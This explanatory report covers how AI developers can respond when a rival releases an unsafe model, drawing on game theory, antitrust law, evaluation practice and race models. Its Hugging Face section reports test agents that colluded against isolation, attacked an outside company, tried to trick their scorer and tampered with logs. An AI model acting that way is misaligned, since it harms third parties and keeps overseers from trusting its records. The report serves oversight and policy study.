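# How rival AI developers can respond when one of them releases an unsafe system

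## The problem one unsafe release creates for the other developers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. A handful of them compete for the same customers, and each largely decides for itself how much testing and protection a new model needs before release. A release is unsafe when the model lacks safeguards that match the serious harm it could do or enable. How the other companies respond helps determine whether such a release stays an exception or becomes normal practice.

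Suppose there are five frontier developers, A to E. Each has a new model that can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. A, B, C and D train their models to refuse to do this for ordinary users, monitor for misuse, and give full access only to security firms they have vetted. E takes none of these precautions and sells an equally capable model to anyone who pays.

E's release can harm anyone. Criminals can use the model to attack a hospital that has never dealt with E, and the safeguards in A's own product won't prevent it. Economists call harm to people outside a sale a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. A serious enough incident could also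 lead to heavy regulation of A, B, C and D, even though they did nothing to cause it.

E's release also puts commercial pressure on the other four. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, which irritates paying customers. If A's safeguards block a security consultant's work, the consultant can switch to E's model. Developers already compete to reduce such blocks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it advertised about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

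The harm and the pressure are separate problems. The harm would occur even if A changed nothing, and it gives A a reason to want E stopped. A would still face the pressure if E's model never hurt anyone, and that pressure is a reason to do as E did.

### What the other four can do

A company in A's position has five broad options, some of which it can combine:

1. Copy E, and drop the safeguards that put A at a disadvantage.
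2. Keep its own safeguards and accept the lost business.
3. Slow down together with the other developers, ideally including E.
4. Punish E, for example by shutting it out of joint safety work.
5. Call on government to restrain E, or to set one rule for all five.

Slowing down together gained prominent supporters in 2026. On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements would prove to be a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor the leading companies.

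Government intervention also has advocates. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, a bill that would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published five elements he wants in AI legislation, and thezvi's *AI #197* notes that the company had taken some steps towards them on its own.

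A's earlier promises are one limit on its choice. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. Under such a policy, a developer might have to offer a model that can guide a beginner through a cyberattack only to vetted customers until outside testers have tried and failed to break its protections. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it.

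Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what rivals may agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Rivals may not fix prices, and courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without weighing the reasons for them. A developer can delay its own launch, but if two developers promise each other to delay, their promise has the form of an output limit. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court might treat it as one even if the motive is safety. Felstead also argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from working together on safety, even when they have little reason to fear one.

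### Terms from game theory

Writers on this subject borrow heavily from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Cooperating means giving something up for the common good on the understanding that others will too. Defecting means gaining an advantage by doing less than the others do or have agreed to do, like a flatmate who cooks in the shared kitchen every night and never washes a pan. For AI developers, cooperating means spending the time and money that safety takes. Askell and colleagues stress that companies that cooperate on safety can still compete over research and products.

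In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose two shops on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. Opening lets a shop take the other's customers if the other is closed, and keep its own if the other is open. So both open, and each takes in about as much per week as if both had closed.

Cooperation is easier to achieve in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do and to defect if they do not. For example, two people moving a heavy sofa will each lift if the other does, but neither will try to lift it alone. Players in an assurance game will cooperate if each believes the others will do their part, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma that belief only makes defecting more tempting.

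Such belief often depends on a credible commitment, a promise others believe because, when the time comes, the promiser will benefit from keeping it or be penalized for breaking it. For example, a tenant's promise to leave a flat clean is credible when the landlord holds a deposit.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that no company could be confident the others would follow, which is how an assurance game fails. But the labs would also have carried on if each had meant to do so whatever the others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Better verification might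 make cooperation possible in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the incentive to defect.

Askell and colleagues point out that a prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt when the same players face it repeatedly. A company that defects today may face retaliation next year.

### The argument for treating safety as a collective problem

Researchers had built mathematical models of an AI race by 2013. A 2019 paper by Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, reframed the race as a question about companies, their incentives and what they could do for one another. Much of the later debate starts from that paper.

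In ordinary industries, they argue, companies have selfish reasons to make their products safe, because customers pay more for safe goods, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. They find each of these incentives weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex neural network, and even its makers struggle to. Many of the victims of a failure would be people who never bought anything. A large enough disaster could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the potential harm is greatest. In 2019, there was also little regulation aimed at AI.

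In a race where first place is worth more than second, and second more than third, a company can improve its expected place by cutting its testing to move faster. This worsens everyone else's expected place, which gives the other companies a reason to cut their testing too. Once they all have, each holds roughly the place it would have held anyway but is developing a riskier system. This is a collective action problem because everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each company expects to do better by defecting.

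Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety. On this account, competition does harm when there is no such minimum. Some collective action problems among companies are good for the public. Price wars are one example, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from cooperating to end them.

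The paper lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another to reciprocate, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose little if they cooperate and others don't, they gain little by defecting while others cooperate, and they would all be badly hurt if everyone defected. E's release weakens at least the first condition, trust. B now has less reason to expect restraint from anyone, and A has less reason to expect it from B.

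The paper describes its argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and it acknowledges that this might not hold in AI. Studies of other markets have often found that late entrants do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. For simplicity, the paper also treats cooperation as a yes-or-no matter, although a company can do more or less for safety, and can defect without meaning to if it underestimates a risk.

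Later behaviour has also been mixed, so competitive pressure evidently does not push every company the same way at once. Within 72 hours in July 2026, SpaceXAI released a model in possible breach of SB 53, a Californian AI law, while Meta released one with a safety evaluation report that came close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported both releases and described the two companies as not normally known for good safety practice.

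### How short the leads are

According to the 2019 account, close competition makes the problem worse because a company has more to gain from cutting corners on safety when a rival is close behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has lasted 100. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. The most recent changes in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models look like this, with the days counted from one release to the next:

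| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 47 |
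| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | – |

The lead looks steadier when counted by company, because OpenAI's models were mostly overtaken by other OpenAI models. Over these ten months, OpenAI was out of first place for only 23 days before Anthropic passed it. Even Anthropic's lead is doubtful, since another edition of the index gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.29 points and Claude Fable 5 161.00. This puts OpenAI ahead, but by far less than the margin of error. It is safer to conclude that several companies are so close to the top that their order depends on small differences in measurement.

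The crowding continued in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

This is why a developer that delays a release risks losing its lead. Suppose A wants two more months to test its safeguards. The median record has stood for less time than that, so a model that would have led the field on its planned date will more often than not launch behind another one, unless A would have set the next record itself. A developer that loses the lead may regain it, though. Askell and colleagues observed that AI development may be a race with no finishing line, and OpenAI retook the top place about three weeks after Google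 passed it.

Waiting also improves safety less when others are close behind. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot easily keep safeguards in place. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the overall leader by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That method counts an open model as having caught up once the older leader is no longer clearly better; if the open model must score higher, the gap is six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put its own V4 model three to six months behind the leaders. If A holds back a dangerous capability, the world may therefore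 have only months before something comparable circulates freely, though those months could be valuable to people who repair software.

The gap between American and Chinese models also limits how much American companies can slow down. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In the essay Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

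### A less tidy case

Actual releases are less clear-cut than the hypothetical, in which everybody knows that E's model has no safeguards. In April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model highly capable at cyberattacks, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which appeared to be nearly as capable. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users and reserved the full capability for customers it had vetted.

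The UK government's AI Security Institute tested those protections and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final version, so a rival that wanted to know whether GPT-5.5 was safe had only OpenAI's word to go on, as Transformer put it.

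## Establishing that a rival's system is unsafe

Before A can respond to E's release, it has to know that the release was unsafe. Real developers nearly always say they took precautions, and the people best placed to check are the developer's own staff. So A has to rely on what E publishes, what A can learn by using E's model, what outside testers report, and what comes out after something goes wrong.

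### What a competitor can find out

The usual starting point is the system card, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model and what it found. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York law already require system cards. From E's card, A can learn which dangers E tested for and roughly how the model did. But E chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results, and A can't see what E left out.

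Anthropic also wants developers to publish regular risk reports on their overall position and pay for at least one independent review. thezvi supports the idea but doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He points out that even Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

Once E's model is on sale, A can test it. Competitors can make specific, unflattering findings about each other and publish them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in August 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that the two companies had agreed to test each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, meaning that they behaved as people intended, but it saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1,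 especially over misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at prioritising instructions correctly but weaker at resisting jailbreaks.

The exercise also had limits. Both companies relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards, which would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the model itself, and the product on sale may be safer. OpenAI (2026) later gave the same warning about cyber evaluations, some of which deliberately lower safeguards to measure what a model can do. The findings were also dated by the time they came out, because both companies had released newer models, which they said had improved. A clean result also proves little, because no single team can think of all the useful tests, as Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted by VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

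A rival also needs access to the system. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI called its use standard industry practice. Anthropic left access open for safety evaluation, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, but a developer with something to hide could refuse it.

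Outside testers can often learn more about a system than a rival can. The best known are METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time, so stopping earlier would have made the product seem much safer than it was.

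METR also reviews developers' risk reports. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A rival gets METR's conclusions without most of that evidence, and may get them late. According to METR's list of its work, it published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, and its review of the same section of the August report on 5 November. Each review appeared more than two months after the report, and the median record-setting model has lost the top place by then.

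All this testing depends on the developer's consent and on a few small organisations. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* gives a figure of $10 million for CAISI. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Testers may also see the wrong version. For example, the UK institute could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

Incident reports can reveal what the tests missed, but the developer usually writes the first account. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, includes the episode in a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Incident counts are also hard to compare, because a company that searches its records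 thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look.

Employees may know about problems that no report mentions. But they may lose their jobs for speaking up, may have seen only part of the company's work, and usually can't hand over the documents a rival would need to check their claims. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (December 2026) still listed whistleblower protection for AI staff and mandatory incident reporting to Congress among the measures that might pass.

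### How E can deny that its release was unsafe

A and E may disagree about what even good evidence means, because each developer sets its own thresholds. Suppose A's safety framework requires it to restrict access to any model that makes a skilled attacker much faster, while E's requires this only for a model that can break into a well-defended system without human help. An outside tester finds that both companies' models greatly speed up skilled attackers but can't complete an attack alone. A then has to restrict its model, but E can leave its own unrestricted, publish the result in full, and truthfully say that it followed its policy.

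E could also appeal to marginal risk, the risk its release adds to what already exists. If similar models are already on sale, E can argue that its own adds little risk, even if the total is high.

A common threshold would remove some of these arguments, but someone has to write it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because it specified preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the assessing bodies.

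### How often a good test accuses the wrong developer

Suppose the developers do agree on a definition, and A has a good test for it. The test flags 90% of unsafe releases and only 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that 10% of all releases are unsafe. Out of 100 releases, A would see this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

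Half of the flagged releases are safe. The test rarely makes a mistake about a safe release, but there are nine times as many safe releases for it to make mistakes about. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(unsafe, given a flag) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The figures are invented. The share of flagged releases that are safe depends heavily on the share of all releases that are unsafe, which nobody knows. If only 2% of all releases were unsafe, about 84% of the flagged ones would be safe, compared with about 21% if 30% were unsafe.

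With the original figures, retaliating automatically after every flag would punish an innocent developer half the time. If A retaliates by dropping its own safeguards, a false alarm about E also leads A to release a system that really is unsafe. B's test will probably flag that system, and if B follows the same policy, it will drop its safeguards too.

Adding testers can increase the share of accusations that are false. Suppose A, B, C and D each test E's model, each has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe release, their mistakes are independent, and a flag from any one of them triggers retaliation by all. The chance that at least one of them flags a safe release is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If 90 of 100 releases are safe, they would accuse about 31 of those and practically all of the ten unsafe ones, so about three quarters of the accused releases would be safe.

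Requiring a second test to confirm the first reduces false accusations. If the second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent, it will confirm about eight of the nine unsafe releases that the first flagged and about one of the nine safe ones. About 90% of the remaining accusations would then be correct. However, the two tests together miss 19% of unsafe releases, compared with 10% for one test. The benefit also shrinks if both testers rely on the same documents from E or share a blind spot, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

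A single flag is therefore a good reason for A to ask E questions, request data or commission another test, since these do little harm if the alarm is false. A should get confirmation from someone with different evidence before it cuts E off or weakens its own safeguards. Waiting is also risky if people are already using a dangerous model, which is a reason to arrange the second test in advance.

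### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of which it had not released to the public. The attack is evidence about how OpenAI ran its tests, but it doesn't show that any product OpenAI was selling lacked suitable safeguards. A rival could hardly have discovered the attack by testing those products.

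OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A week later, METR set out what an independent investigation of such an incident would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these requirements included complete records of the agents' actions, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the ability to rerun the same models.

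OpenAI then let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days on site from 29 July. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

Two reports on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one published jointly by METR and Redwood. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) describes OpenAI's report as the findings of an internal investigation and notes that the company had still not disclosed everything. In the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages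 and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The next day, Redwood posted a short summary in which Greenblatt (2026) stressed that the agents had spent days trying to trick the scorer and had tried to tamper with logs. The joint report found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators of future incidents will have to ask whether an AI system has altered the records they are reading.

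A rival can't treat the joint report as confirmation of OpenAI's own. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's handling of the investigation, its plans to fix the problem, and checking the claims in its report. OpenAI set the range of dates and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

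The investigators also disclosed a conflict that anyone invited to investigate will face, because a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They wrote that this had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to them beyond what the report noted.

The August reports concentrated on one attack. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called that attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) traces the number to OpenAI, which had told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the state's claims. OpenAI replied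 that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. That reply has some support, since Anthropic had disclosed that its own models got into outside organisations' systems during tests.

An investigation with unusually good access took four weeks to explain one incident and left other questions about OpenAI's conduct unanswered. A competitor that wanted to act in July would have known little more than that the attack had happened.

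### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to having such evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI progress. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access that day.

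Evaluators already inside a company could fill several of the gaps that A faces. They wouldn't have to wait for an incident or an invitation, and they could compare what the company says with what it does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that they could check this at the level of "nuts and bolts".

His precedent is banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners, and banks get far more scrutiny. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasted the six METR researchers at Anthropic with the rotating teams of examiners at large banks, and said six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

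Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cited unnamed sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

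The letter also argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced much stronger terms for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start on lower tiers. SecureBio,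 a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is on the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The main arrangements at the two companies are as follows:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
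| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards desired results | Covers one run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
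| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics quickly said that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This rule is unlikely to encourage whistleblowers.

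OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but observed that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A competitor that doubts OpenAI's word would want that check most.

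Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees. They also get real access to OpenAI's work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it may share unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things.

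Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the September promise, though thezvi thinks neither company has fully delivered it. How useful either arrangement is to a rival depends on what the evaluators publish and whether they apply the same standard to everyone. A measure discussed in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for any one team to compare one company with another.

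Both programmes are voluntary, so a developer like E can refuse to let anyone in. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for five elements to be written into law, including embedded evaluators.

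## Predicting whether the other developers will cut safety too

Once A has good evidence that E's release is unsafe, it has to guess what B, C and D will do. If they keep their safeguards, A loses some customers to E alone. If they copy E, A may be the only careful developer left in a market where care brings in no money. B, C and D have to make the same guess about A.

Researchers have built mathematical models of when a race leads developers to cut safety, and have since had people and language models play through one of them. A can use this work to decide what to find out about B, such as how close behind it is and what it would lose in a disaster, but not to estimate how likely B is to copy E.

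### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

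A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity and ranges from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability varies at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is low, the gaps in capability are small compared with what a team could gain by cutting safety, so a less capable team can win by taking more risk. When µ is high, the most capable team usually wins.

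Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team can then afford some safety, but if it takes too many precautions, the runner-up will overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, Armstrong and his co-authors find that

safety of the winner = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.2, because the leader has a 40% chance of success and the runner-up values that success at 0.5. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen 0.5, the runner-up could have won with a safety level just under 0.3, which would have been worth almost 0.3 to it,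 compared with 0.25 for losing.

If the lead doubles to 0.4, the winner's safety doubles to 0.8. If enmity doubles to 1 instead, the winner's safety halves to 0.2, and disaster becomes 80% likely. So A should worry more about B if B is in a close contest and would hate to see its rival win. The short leads at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index suggest the contest is close, although nobody knows how to convert index points into Δ.

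Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. When all capabilities are public and µ is no greater than e, the formula for n teams is

average risk = 1 − µ / (e × (n + 1)).

Other formulas cover the remaining cases. With µ = 1, they give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
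|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk throughout. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which would have a similar effect.

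Adding teams usually raises the risk too. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

More surprisingly, the risk in every row of the table is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has a reason to cut safety that a team without this knowledge lacks. Risk can be higher or lower when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. At an enmity of 0.5, the table shows less risk when all capabilities are public. But with µ = 2, two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public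 and 33% when each team knows only its own.

This is a reason for evaluators to keep a developer's unreleased progress confidential, not an argument against embedded evaluators or system cards. The information in the model concerns capability, and a rival can learn about safeguards without learning how strong the developer's next system will be. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

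The model has one finishing line, and each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers release new systems every few months, earn money along the way, and can change their minds about safety.

### Sharing a market

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, include those earnings. In their race, two developers sell products in every round and share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A safe developer works at speed 1 and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe developer works at a higher speed, s, and pays nothing. The usual figures are b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. A simplified version of the payoffs in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, gives a developer the following earnings in one round:

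| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 4/2 − 1 = 1.0 | 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2.0 |

On these figures alone, both developers will be unsafe and neither will regret it, since each earns 2.0 instead of 1.0. The situation can be a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer's recklessness can also hurt that developer.

Suppose an unsafe developer loses everything with probability r, while a safe one is unaffected. The unsafe developer's expected payoff is then 2.4 × (1 − r) against a safe rival and 2.0 × (1 − r) against an unsafe one. The thresholds below were calculated for this report from Han and colleagues' payoffs and do not appear in their papers.

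Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if 2.0 × (1 − r) is more than 1.0, which means that r is below 0.5. Recklessness is the better reply to a safe rival if 2.4 × (1 − r) is more than 1.0, or r is below about 0.583. It is the better reply to an unsafe rival if 2.0 × (1 − r) is more than 0.6, or r is below 0.7. The result is four different situations:

| Chance that an unsafe developer loses everything | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to an unsafe rival | Situation |
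|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Mutual recklessness pays the firms best |
| 0.5 to 0.583 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.583 to 0.7 | Safe | Unsafe | Assurance game |
| Above 0.7 | Safe | Safe | Safety is best whatever the rival does |

The order of the situations is useful, but the exact numbers mean little. An agreement can help the developers only in the two middle situations, where r is between 0.5 and 0.7, because they don't want one when r is lower and don't need one when it is higher.

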